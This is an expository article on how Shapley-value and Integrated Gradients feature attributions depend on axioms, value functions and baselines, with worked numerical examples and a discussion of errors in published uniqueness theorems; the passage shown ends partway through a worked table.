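# Why Shapley-value explanations can mislead when their axioms do not fit the data

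## What is a Shapley-value explanation?

A Shapley-value explanation divides one prediction of a machine-learning model among the model's input variables, called features. Suppose a bank uses a model to rate loan applicants. The explanation of one applicant's rating gives each feature, such as income or age, a score, or attribution. The score is meant to show how far that feature pushed the rating above or below a reference rating. The rule for calculating the scores comes from cooperative game theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how a group should share what its members earn together. Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953. Most users meet it through SHAP, a family of methods and a software library that apply it to model predictions. For tabular data it has become the de facto standard, as Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues note in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026).

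Defenders of the method cite a theorem that Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions, called axioms. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, accept the theorem but advise against using the scores as explanations outside a few narrow settings. The disagreement is about how to turn a prediction into a game.

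### A game worked by hand

A cooperative game consists of players, numbered 1 to $n$, and a value function $v$. For every group $S$ of players, called a coalition, $v(S)$ is the amount the group could earn without the others. An empty group earns nothing, so $v(\varnothing)=0$. The full set of players, $N$, earns $v(N)$, and the problem is how to divide this amount among them.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, told a story to workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. In it, three men together win one dollar for each question that the best of them gets right. The men, called Adam, Ben and Carl here, get five, four and zero questions right, so the group wins five dollars.

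Suppose the men join one at a time, and each is credited with the amount he adds to the winnings, called his marginal contribution. If Adam joins first, he adds 5 dollars, and Ben then adds nothing because his four correct answers do not beat Adam's five. If Ben joins first, he adds 4 dollars, and Adam then adds only 1. There is no reason to prefer one order over another, so Shapley's rule averages each man's marginal contributions over all six orders.

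| Order of arrival | Adam adds | Ben adds | Carl adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, Ben, Carl | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Adam, Carl, Ben | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, Adam, Carl | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Ben, Carl, Adam | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Carl, Adam, Ben | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Carl, Ben, Adam | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3 | 2 | 0 |

*The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes the resulting number as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. When Lundberg and Lee asked 52 people to divide the 5 dollars, the answers were much closer to the Shapley split than to the output of rival methods. So people seem to find the split fair, at least in a three-player game whose rules they know.

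### The formula and the four axioms

With more players the table of orders grows quickly, and it is easier to group the orders by who has already arrived. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\not\ni i}q_S\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],\qquad q_S=\frac{|S|!\,(n-1-|S|)!}{n!}.$$

The sum covers every coalition $S$ that does not contain $i$, and the term in square brackets is the marginal contribution of $i$ to that coalition. The weight $q_S$ is the share of all $n!$ orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. Those members can arrive in $|S|!$ orders, and the players after $i$ in $(n-1-|S|)!$ orders. Adam can join four coalitions. He adds 5 to the empty coalition (weight 1/3), 1 to Ben (1/6), 5 to Carl (1/6) and 1 to Ben and Carl together (1/3), so the weighted sum is again 3.

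The men could also split the money equally, or Adam could keep all of it. Shapley justified his rule by writing down conditions that a fair division should meet and proving that only his rule meets them all. Machine-learning papers usually list four conditions, which *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) states as follows.

- Efficiency: $\sum_{i\in N}\phi_i(v)=v(N)$. The shares add up to exactly what the whole group earned. Other papers call this completeness or local accuracy.
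- Symmetry: if $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S\cup\{j\})$ for every $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i(v)=\phi_j(v)$. Two players who would add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- Dummy: if $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every $S$ without $i$, then $\phi_i(v)=0$. A player who never changes what a coalition earns gets nothing.
- Additivity: $\phi_i(v+w)=\phi_i(v)+\phi_i(w)$, where $(v+w)(S)=v(S)+w(S)$. If the same people play two games, a player's share of the combined winnings is the sum of that player's shares in each.

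Shapley himself listed three axioms, because one of them covered both efficiency and dummy, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry shows.

The quiz shows how the axioms determine an answer without any averaging. The winnings can be split into two smaller games. In one, a coalition earns 4 dollars if it contains Adam or Ben, since either man can win that much alone. In the other, a coalition earns 1 more dollar if it contains Adam. Carl is a dummy in both games and gets nothing. Adam and Ben are interchangeable in the 4-dollar game, so symmetry and efficiency give them 2 dollars each. Ben is also a dummy in the 1-dollar game, so Adam gets that dollar. By additivity, Adam gets 3 dollars in total, Ben 2 and Carl 0. Every game can be split into simple games like these, some of them subtracted, so the four axioms together allow only one answer.

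### Turning a prediction into a game

To explain a prediction $f(x)$, where $f$ is the model and $x$ the input, we treat the features as the players. The value $v(S)$ is the output we would expect from the model if we knew only the features in $S$. The model needs a number for every feature, so the analyst has to substitute something for the absent ones. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) defines three common ways to do this. In the formulas, $x_S$ stands for the features in $S$ at their actual values, $\bar S$ for the absent features and $X$ for a random member of the population.

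The baseline value function, $v(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})$, gives each absent feature its value in one reference input $x'$, the baseline. A bank might use an average applicant as its baseline, or one who barely qualifies for a loan.

The marginal value function, $v(S)=E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$, fills in the absent features from the data, regardless of the values of the present ones, and averages the model's outputs. Many papers call it interventional because it removes the dependence between present and absent features, much as an experimenter's intervention would.

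The conditional value function, $v(S)=E\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$, fills in the absent features from their distribution given the values of the present ones. For an applicant with a high income, it would fill in the debts that people with high incomes tend to have.

In all three cases the value of the empty coalition is generally not zero but a reference prediction, either the output at the baseline or the average output over the data. The Shapley formula still works because, as Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026) point out in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, it uses only differences of $v$, so a constant cancels. But efficiency for a prediction becomes $\sum_i\phi_i=f(x)-v(\varnothing)$, so the scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the reference, not to the prediction itself.

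Shapley-value explanations consider every coalition of features because hiding one feature at a time can miss features that affect the output. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate this with a model that returns 1 if at least one of two binary features equals 1. For the input (1, 1), hiding either feature leaves the output at 1, so a method that hides one feature at a time gives both a score of zero. The Shapley value instead averages what each feature adds over both orders in which the features can be revealed. If all four combinations of values are equally likely, the expected output is 3/4 when neither feature is known and 1 once either is known. The first feature revealed therefore adds 1/4 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 1/8 on average. The two scores add up to 1/4, the difference between the expected output of 3/4 and the actual output of 1.

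Computing the scores exactly takes a lot of computation because a model with 30 features has more than a billion coalitions. Štrumbelj and Kononenko therefore estimate the scores by sampling, and their later paper, *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (2014), gives the procedure in its simplest form. To score feature $i$, they draw a random order of the features and a random row $w$, then build two inputs. The first takes its values from $x$ for every feature up to and including $i$ in that order, and from $w$ for the rest. The second is the same except that it also takes feature $i$ from $w$. They run the model on both inputs, record the difference, repeat this many times and average the results.

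This shortcut assumes that the features are independent of one another. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional value function, but they assumed independence too, to keep the calculation feasible, which turns the conditional function into the marginal one. A table by Kumar and colleagues shows that KernelSHAP, the general-purpose algorithm in Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, is defined with the conditional function but estimates values for the marginal one. TreeSHAP, a faster algorithm for models built from decision trees, has a conditional version and a marginal version. Two analysts can therefore both report "SHAP values" for the same prediction but have used different value functions.

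### Integrated Gradients

A related method for neural networks does not use coalitions. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) starts from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an input changes. The gradient at $x$ alone can miss a feature that affects the output. For example, a one-feature model's output might equal its input up to 1 and stay at 1 for larger inputs. The output rises from 0 to 1 between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, but the slope at 2 is zero, so a method that uses only that slope gives the feature no credit.

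Integrated Gradients adds up the slopes along the whole way from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha\,(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$, with all features changing together. The integral is the average slope with respect to feature $i$ along that line, and the factor in front is the distance the feature travels. In the one-feature model, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the model's output. In general, the scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, so the method satisfies efficiency.

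The Integrated Gradients formula corresponds to the Aumann–Shapley rule of 1974, which economists use to share the cost of a project among participants whose demands vary continuously. The rule extends Shapley's idea, but its answers can differ from the Shapley value. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients credits the whole change in output to the first feature, because it is the smaller one all along the line from baseline to input. The Shapley value with the same baseline gives each feature 1/2, because the output stays at 0 until both features have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective".

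They had a practical motive as well. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and far too many orders to compute, while Integrated Gradients needs between 20 and 300 runs of the network. It needs a gradient, however, so it can't be used on models built from decision trees. They also argued that their method was the only one of its kind to satisfy certain axioms. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) offers four new sets of axioms to replace them.

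### The case where every version agrees

All these definitions coincide when the model is linear and the features are independent. Suppose a bank computes a rating in points as

$$f = 500 + 2\cdot\text{income} - 3\cdot\text{debt} + 4\cdot\text{years in job},$$

with income and debt in thousands of dollars. The average applicant earns 50, owes 20 and has been in the same job for 5 years, so the average rating is 560. One applicant earns 65, owes 28 and started work 2 years ago. This applicant's rating is 554.

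| Feature | Coefficient | Applicant | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 | 65 | 50 | +30 |
| Debt | −3 | 28 | 20 | −24 |
| Years in job | 4 | 2 | 5 | −12 |
| Sum | | | | −6 |

Each score is the feature's coefficient times its distance from its mean, $\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-E[X_i])$, and the scores sum to −6 because the applicant is 6 points below the average. The order in which features are added doesn't matter because the model is additive, so income contributes 30 points whether it is added first or last. The marginal and conditional rules for filling in absent features give the same scores because the features are independent, so an applicant's income doesn't help predict their debt. A baseline at the averages also gives these scores, as does Integrated Gradients from that baseline. The slope for income is 2 everywhere on the line from the baseline to the applicant, and the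 distance is 15, which again gives 30 points.

The Shapley method was designed to generalize this case. Štrumbelj and Kononenko begin their 2014 paper with the same formula, which statisticians already knew as situational importance, and use Shapley values to extend it to models in which features interact. Lundberg and Lee also list the formula, but they give the intercept (500 in the example) as the starting point. The starting point has to be the average prediction, 560, for the scores to add up.

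Even here, a feature that the model uses can get a score of zero. An applicant who owes exactly 20,000 dollars gets a zero for debt because that amount is average, but the model still subtracts 3 points for every further thousand dollars owed.

### From Shapley to SHAP

Shapley's aim in 1953 was an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects in a game, as Hart (2008) puts it in *Shapley Value*, not an explanation of this kind. Economists and political scientists took up his idea.

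Statisticians arrived at the same formula separately, while trying to divide R-squared, the share of the variation in an outcome that a regression explains, among the regression's input variables. Grömping notes in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* that this division is simple and unique if the variables are uncorrelated. If they are correlated, a variable's share depends on when it enters the regression. In 1980, Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed averaging each variable's share over all orders of entry. Few people noticed, probably because ten variables already require 1,024 regressions. Researchers in several fields reinvented the method under names such as hierarchical partitioning and dominance analysis. Acemoglu and colleagues credit Stufken with recognizing it as the Shapley value in 1992, and cite Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001)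 as an early paper that explicitly used the game-theoretic framework.

That game, which divides R-squared among variables, differs from the one used to explain a prediction. Adding a variable never lowers R-squared, so no variable's share can be negative, but adding a feature can raise or lower a prediction, so a feature's score can be negative. The shares also describe a model's fit to a whole data set, while the scores apply to one input.

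Štrumbelj and Kononenko extended Shapley-value explanations to single predictions. Their 2009 version retrained the model on every subset of features. Their 2010 paper instead kept one fixed model and substituted values for the absent features. The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* dates wide adoption to Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper and the Python library that came with it.

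Axioms were attractive partly because nobody had a good way to test explanations. In one common test, a researcher alters the highest-scoring pixels of an image and measures how far the prediction drops. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a large drop may mean that the right pixels scored highest, or that the network had not been trained on images so badly damaged. They turned to axioms because they could think of no empirical test that would separate a faulty attribution method from a faulty model or from the side effects of altering the data.

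The axioms have also been used to choose among competing methods. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods all produce explanations of one form, a reference value plus one number per feature. They proved that, within that form, only the Shapley value satisfies three conditions: local accuracy (their name for efficiency), missingness (a feature absent from the input gets zero) and consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs, its score must not fall. Some people drew legal conclusions from this kind of result. *Shapley Decomposition of R-Squared in Machine Learning Models* (2019) quotes a suggestion that the Shapley value "might be the only legally compliant method" where people have a legal right to an explanation, as in the EU. The suggestion rests on the method's solid theory and its fair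 division of the effects. That theory is about the game $v$, and the model enters it only through the analyst's choice of $v$.

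## What do the axioms guarantee, and about what?

The four axioms apply to the value function $v$, but people who read the scores usually want to know about the model $f$. An analyst builds $v$ for a single input from $f$, a rule for filling in absent features, and usually the data. Two features can therefore have the same role in the model but different roles in the value function.

### One prediction, four sets of scores

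*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) describes a moving company that screens applicants with a model. The model returns 1 ("hire") for men who lift well and 0 for everyone else. Half of the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, 10% are women who don't, and none are women who lift well. For one man who lifts well, the Shapley value divides the credit for the model's prediction in four different ways, depending on how the analyst fills in absent features.

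| Rule for absent features | Reference prediction | Score for being male | Score for lifting well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.50 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| Marginal | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| Each feature drawn separately from the data | 0.45 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| All possible inputs equally likely | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

These Shapley values are exact, so they contain no sampling error. The first three rows satisfy the symmetry axiom, even though the model requires both features and would give the same output if they traded places. The axiom requires equal scores only when two features always add the same amount to $v$. Under the marginal rule, the expected output is 0.5 when we know nothing. It stays at 0.5 when we know only that the applicant is male, since half of all applicants lift well, and is 0.9 when we know only that the applicant lifts well, since 90% of applicants are men.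 Being male therefore adds 0 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, while lifting well adds 0.4 or 0.5.

Sundararajan and Najmi attribute such surprises to "two functions at work". They accept that the axioms hold for a $v$ built from conditional expectations, but argue that the axioms have no natural interpretation there. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) resolve a similar paradox about the dummy axiom. Under the conditional rule, a feature that the model ignores can receive a nonzero score without violating the axiom, because the feature still changes $v$.

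### Which axioms carry over to the model

Each axiom has a counterpart about the model, which is the version most readers have in mind. Whether that counterpart is true depends on the value function.

| Axiom | Statement about the model | Baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Scores add up to the prediction minus the reference prediction | True | True | True |
| Additivity | Scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores | True | True | True if both models are scored on the same list of features |
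| Dummy | A feature that the model ignores gets zero | True | True | Guaranteed only if the feature is independent of the others |
| Symmetry | Features that the model treats alike get equal scores if their values are equal | True if their baseline values are equal too | Guaranteed only if the data also treat them alike | Guaranteed only if the data also treat them alike |

Under the conditional rule, an analyst who scores the members of an ensemble one by one has to use the same feature list for all of them, or the scores may not add up to those of the ensemble. Sundararajan and Najmi report that additivity fails under this rule as well, but their example uses different lists. One model uses only a feature $y$ and the other uses only a feature $x$. They leave $x$ out of the first game and $y$ out of the second, so $y$ scores 22.5 in the first model, nothing in the second, and 13.25 in the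 sum of the two. If both games include both features, $y$ scores 11.25 and 2, which add up to 13.25.

The converse of the dummy axiom doesn't hold, because a feature that the model uses can also score zero, as debt did for the applicant with exactly average debt.

### Three ways an axiom can fail

When critics say that an axiom "fails", they may mean any of three things.

An axiom may not imply the corresponding statement about the model. Suppose a model adds two independent features, each of which is either 1 or 2, and both are 2 in the input. The first feature equals 2 for 90% of the population and the second for only 10%. The model treats them identically, but under either the marginal or the conditional rule the first scores 0.1 and the second 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi, who give the general form of this example, call it a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues disagree, arguing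 that a value far from its mean should score higher because it contributes more to the output's deviation from its mean. That seems right, since the scores have to add up to this deviation. Still, a reader would be wrong to infer from the unequal scores that the model weighs the second feature more heavily.

The statement may also follow only under a false assumption about the data. Lundberg and Lee assumed that features were independent to compute SHAP values. Among the moving company's applicants, lifting well and being male are not independent, because every good lifter is a man. The conditional rule in their definition gives being male a score of 0.028, but the marginal rule that KernelSHAP uses gives it 0.050. Both calculations are mathematically correct, and the scores differ only because KernelSHAP assumes independence.

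Finally, an axiom may carry over to the model and still be unsuitable for the purpose. Kumar and colleagues link some of the problems with Shapley-value explanations to the axioms themselves, whichever value function the analyst picks. They describe a proposal by Frye and colleagues for cases in which one feature is known to determine another. An analyst might then want to give all the credit to the cause and none to its effect, but symmetry can forbid this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, cites counterexamples for feature selection by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, in which the axioms do not make the Shapley value a suitable guide to which features a model should keep.

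More data or a better estimate of the conditional distribution can help when the problem is the assumption about the data, but not when the axiom doesn't imply the statement or doesn't suit the task.

### What the uniqueness theorem leaves open

By Shapley's theorem, only one rule satisfies all four axioms in every game on a fixed, finite set of players. Uniqueness requires all four axioms. Kumar and colleagues note that dropping any one of symmetry, dummy and additivity allows other ways of dividing the total.

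The theorem does not determine the value function $v$. Each row of the moving company's table is the only division that satisfies the axioms for its own value function, and the theorem provides no basis for preferring one row to another. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes Shapley values as unique for a given model, input and "specified value function". Merrick and Taly complain that earlier papers dwell on the axioms and offer little justification for the games. Lundberg and Lee's theorem holds for a given "simplified input mapping", which amounts to a rule for absent features. Their reason for then choosing conditional expectations, to align SHAP closely with several existing methods, may be sensible but does not come from the axioms.

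### The error in the 2017 theorem

Lundberg and Lee's theorem also has a mathematical error. It adapts Young's 1985 result that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity, which is the game-theory version of consistency. Lundberg and Lee kept local accuracy, missingness and consistency but dropped symmetry, because they wrongly argued that consistency already implies it in their setting.

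Sundararajan and Najmi give a counterexample. The model is the product $x_1x_2x_3$, and all three features equal 1 in the input. In the population, each feature is independently 1 with a small probability, say 0.01, and otherwise 0. The Shapley value gives each feature about 1/3. Another method always adds the features in the order $x_1, x_2, x_3$ and credits each with the resulting increase in expected output. The expected output rises from 0.000001 to 0.0001, then to 0.01 and then to 1, so the third feature gets 0.99, the second 0.0099 and the first almost nothing.

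This method is unfair to the first feature, but it meets all three conditions. Local accuracy holds because each step starts where the previous one ended, so the steps add up to the total. Missingness holds because a missing feature adds nothing. Consistency holds because each score is a single marginal contribution. If a change to the model lowers none of a feature's marginal contributions, it can't lower this one. The same reasoning applies to any weighted average over orders, so infinitely many methods meet the three conditions.

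In a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, Van Batenburg (2025) finds the mistake at a step where the original proof swaps two features. The swap gives the required result only if symmetry already holds, so the argument is circular. The thesis also includes a smaller counterexample, in which two features are worth 1 each alone and 3 together. A fixed-order method gives them 2 and 1, while the Shapley value gives each 1.5.

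Van Batenburg found two more problems, which arise when a feature is missing from the input. First, the printed formula bases its weights on the total number of features instead of the number present. Suppose one of three features is missing, and the other two are worth 1 each alone and 2 together. The formula gives them 1/2 each, so the scores add up to 1 instead of 2. Second, symmetry contradicts the remaining conditions if it extends to missing features. A missing feature must get zero, so a present feature that would contribute just as much must also get zero, which leaves no feature to receive the credit. The corrected theorem applies symmetry and consistency only to the features that are present. Together with local accuracy and missingness, these restricted conditions uniquely determine the Shapley value, with weights based on the number of present features.

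The correction doesn't change the Shapley value, which satisfies symmetry, but it undercuts an argument against rival methods. Lundberg and Lee concluded that any method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency, yet the fixed-order method violates neither. Anyone excluding such methods must therefore defend symmetry itself, the axiom that an analyst with causal knowledge may want to give up. Sarpong and Commey repeat the mistake by restating the 2017 theorem without symmetry.

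### Continuous features and the choice of path

In Shapley's theorem, a player is either in a coalition or out of it, but a feature such as income can also take values between its baseline and its actual value. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that when features are continuous and the axioms are stated as properties of the model, infinitely many methods satisfy all four axioms.

When we restate the axioms in the form readers care about, they no longer single out one method. Baseline Shapley, which is the Shapley value with the baseline value function, and Integrated Gradients both satisfy all four axioms, and so does any weighted average of the two. Shapley's theorem still holds, because it concerns methods that use only $v$, which gives the model's output at the baseline, at the input and at mixtures of the two. Integrated Gradients also uses the model's behavior at points in between.

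Take the model $f=(x_1+x_2)^3$, the input (5, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0). The output rises from 0 to 216. Baseline Shapley needs the outputs at the two mixed inputs, $f(5,0)=125$ and $f(0,1)=1$:

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[(125-0)+(216-1)\bigr]=170,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[(1-0)+(216-125)\bigr]=46.$$

Integrated Gradients follows the straight line $(5\alpha,\alpha)$, on which the slope with respect to either feature is $3(6\alpha)^2=108\alpha^2$. The average slope is 36, so

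$$\mathrm{IG}_1=5\times 36=180,\qquad \mathrm{IG}_2=1\times 36=36.$$

Both pairs add up to 216. Averaging the two methods would give 175 and 41, and it would also satisfy the four axioms.

With two features, the baseline and the input can be plotted as opposite corners of a rectangle. Baseline Shapley averages each feature's contribution over the two routes along the edges, while Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal. Sundararajan and Najmi connect the two methods by splitting each feature's change from baseline to input into many small steps, treating each step as a separate player, and averaging over all orders. As the steps shrink, the routes concentrate near the diagonal and, for a smooth model, the scores approach those of Integrated Gradients.

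To pick one method, they add two axioms. Both methods satisfy affine scale invariance, which means that switching a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves the scores unchanged. The axiom that decides between them is a different one in each case:

- Demand monotonicity selects Baseline Shapley. If the output never falls as a feature rises, then raising that feature in the input, with everything else fixed, must not lower its score.
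- Proportionality selects Integrated Gradients. If the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores must be proportional to the feature values.

On the cube, Baseline Shapley breaks proportionality because its scores are in the ratio 170 to 46 rather than 5 to 1. Integrated Gradients breaks demand monotonicity on the model that returns the smaller of two inputs. With a baseline of zero and an input of (2, 3), it assigns the full output of 2 to the first feature, which is the smaller. If the first feature rises to 4, the second becomes the smaller and gets all the credit, so the first feature's score drops from 2 to 0 even though the output rises. Under the same change, Baseline Shapley raises the first feature's score from 1 to 1.5.

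These uniqueness results also needed correcting. Sundararajan and Najmi took them from the economics of cost sharing, as Sundararajan and colleagues had done for Integrated Gradients in 2017. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the results don't carry over to models, because in cost sharing extra demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share. A model's output can fall when an input increases, and its attribution scores can be negative.

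Lundstrom and colleagues' counterexample to the 2017 claim uses the product $x_1x_2$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). A path that goes through (0, 1) and then (1, 1) gives the first feature a score of 1 and the second a score of −1, even though the second feature and the output have the same values at the input as at the baseline. The method that uses this path still satisfies the axioms that were supposed to rule it out. Lundstrom and colleagues fix the results by adding a condition called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if moving any feature toward its input value never lowers the output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* then proves that only Integrated Gradients satisfies this condition together with linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance and proportionality.

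A correct proof doesn't make proportionality a good requirement for a model. In the same paper's example, a return depends only on the total dollars invested, so each investor should be paid in proportion to what they put in. The paper acknowledges that the axiom looks more sensible there than in machine learning. Dollars can be added together because they are interchangeable, but a bank has little reason to add an applicant's age to their income.

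Integrated Gradients seems better than the Shapley value when one feature is raised to a much higher power than another. For the model $x_1^{100}x_2$, with a zero baseline and an input of (2, 2), the Shapley value splits the credit equally, while Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 of it to the first feature. The paper calls the equal split naive. It also concludes that there is probably no single best attribution method.

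### How much the baseline matters

The scores depend on the baseline even after an analyst has chosen a method. This includes the scores for the bank's linear model, on which the methods agree once the baseline is fixed. Here are the scores from three baselines for the applicant rated 554 (income 65, debt 28, 2 years in the job).

| Baseline (income, debt, years) | Its rating | Income | Debt | Years in job | Sum |
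|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (50, 20, 5) | 560 | +30 | −24 | −12 | −6 |
| All zeros (0, 0, 0) | 500 | +130 | −84 | +8 | +54 |
| A successful applicant (70, 20, 3) | 592 | −10 | −24 | −4 | −38 |

Income helps this applicant compared with the average but hurts compared with the successful applicant, and time in the job also changes sign. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the scores. Images have the same problem. Lundstrom and colleagues note that with an all-black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, even in a picture of a blackbird.

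Scores averaged over many baselines still depend on which baselines are used. Sarpong and Commey work out the scores for the product $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), which is the moving company's rule in numerical form. Each feature gets 1/2 when the baseline is (0, 0), a woman who does not lift well. Being male gets 0 and lifting gets 1 when the baseline is (1, 0), a man who does not lift well. Merrick and Taly prove that marginal scores are averages of such comparisons. Of the company's applicants, 10% are women who do not lift well and 40% are men who do not. The other half are identical to the applicant and contribute nothing. The score for being male is therefore $0.1\times\tfrac12=0.05$, and the score for lifting is $0.1\times\tfrac12+0.4\times1=0.45$, as in the table. If more women applied, the scores would change even though the model stayed the same. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* makes the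 corresponding point about software, where repeated runs with different background data can give different explanations for the same prediction by the same model.

Merrick and Taly recommend making use of this dependence by choosing the references to fit the question, because people who ask why something happened usually mean why it happened instead of something else. A rejected applicant, for example, might want a comparison with people who got the loan. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on everything the applicant can't change, such as age, so that only changeable features receive scores. They concede that choosing a baseline and interpreting its effect puts an extra burden on the user, and that sometimes no baseline is clearly better than another. A baseline that matches the applicant's age can also hide age discrimination, because age gets a score of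 zero even if the model penalizes older applicants heavily.

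## Why can a feature the model ignores receive a score?

The conditional value function can give a score to a feature that the model doesn't use, because it measures how the expected prediction changes when we learn the feature's value. That change can occur if the feature is related to one the model does use. For example, people with larger shoe sizes tend to be taller, so learning someone's shoe size changes the prediction we expect from a model that uses only height.

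### Calculating the conditional value function

Under this rule, $v(S)$ is the model's average output over the people who share the applicant's values for the features in $S$. Sundararajan and Najmi compute it using only the model and a table of data. The analyst runs the model on every row, and the average output is $v(\varnothing)$. To add a feature to the coalition, the analyst deletes every row whose value for that feature differs from the applicant's, then averages the outputs of the remaining rows. Once every feature has been added, only rows identical to the applicant remain, and their average output is the prediction $f(x)$.

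A feature's marginal contribution is the change in the average output when the analyst deletes the rows that disagree with the applicant on that feature. The data alone determine which rows are deleted. If the deleted rows have low outputs, the average rises and the feature gets a positive contribution, even if the model doesn't use it.

### Two features that are always equal

The simplest case comes from Janzing and colleagues. The model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, so it ignores the second feature. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and in the population the two are always equal. Half of the rows are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). For the input (1, 1), the four coalitions have these values:

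- $v(\varnothing)=1/2$, the average output over all rows.
- $v(\{1\})=1$, because the output equals the first feature.
- $v(\{2\})=1$, because only (1, 1) rows remain once we know that the second feature is 1.
- $v(\{1,2\})=1$, the prediction itself.

| Order of arrival | First feature adds | Second feature adds |
|---|---|---|
| First, second | 1/2 | 0 |
| Second, first | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1/4 | 1/4 |

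The ignored feature gets as much credit as the one that determines the output. At (0, 0) both score −1/4.

The dummy axiom still holds for the game. The second feature adds nothing when it joins the first, since $v(\{1,2\})=v(\{1\})=1$, but it raises the value from 1/2 to 1 when it joins the empty coalition, so it is not a dummy player. Its score of 1/4 is required by the other axioms. Both features add the same amount to every coalition they can both join, so symmetry makes their scores equal, and efficiency makes them add up to $1-1/2$. An analyst who wants the second feature to score zero has to change the value function. Under the marginal value function, $v(\{2\})$ is 1/2, which makes the second feature a dummy.

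The features don't have to be identical for this to happen. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works out the scores for a linear model with two features that have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation $\rho$. If the model uses only the second feature, with coefficient $\beta_2$, then

$$\phi_1=\frac{\rho}{2}\,\beta_2x_1,\qquad \phi_2=\beta_2x_2-\frac{\rho}{2}\,\beta_2x_1.$$

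Suppose that $\beta_2$ is 10 points and the correlation is 0.8. An applicant is exactly average on the feature that the model uses and two standard deviations above average on the one it ignores. The applicant's rating is therefore average, but the ignored feature scores +8 and the used feature −8. The used feature's score is negative because someone so far above average on the ignored feature would usually be above average on the used one too, and this applicant isn't.

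### Scores that depend on what else is in the data

Sundararajan and Najmi give several examples where the conditional scores are hard to reconcile with the model. In one, the model returns $y^2$ and ignores $x$. Nearly all of the population is split evenly between the rows $x=1,y=1$ and $x=1,y=2$, and a tiny fraction has $x=5,y=5$. The average output is about 2.5, and the output for the rare row is 25. Either value is enough to identify that row, so whichever feature comes first adds 22.5 and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a score of 11.25.

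The two features are hardly correlated in this example. If one row in 10,000 is the rare one, their correlation is only about 0.07, because $x$ is the same in every other row. An analyst who looked only for strongly correlated features would not expect $x$ to receive half of the credit.

In another case the model is $f=100x+y$, and the rows (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common. Increasing $y$ always raises the output but lowers the score for $y$.

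| | Input (1, 0) | Input (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, nothing known | 67.33 | 67.33 |
| Expected output, only $x$ known | 100.50 | 100.50 |
| Expected output, only $y$ known | 100 | 51 |
| Prediction | 100 | 101 |
| $y$ adds if it comes first | +32.67 | −16.33 |
| $y$ adds if it comes second | −0.50 | +0.50 |
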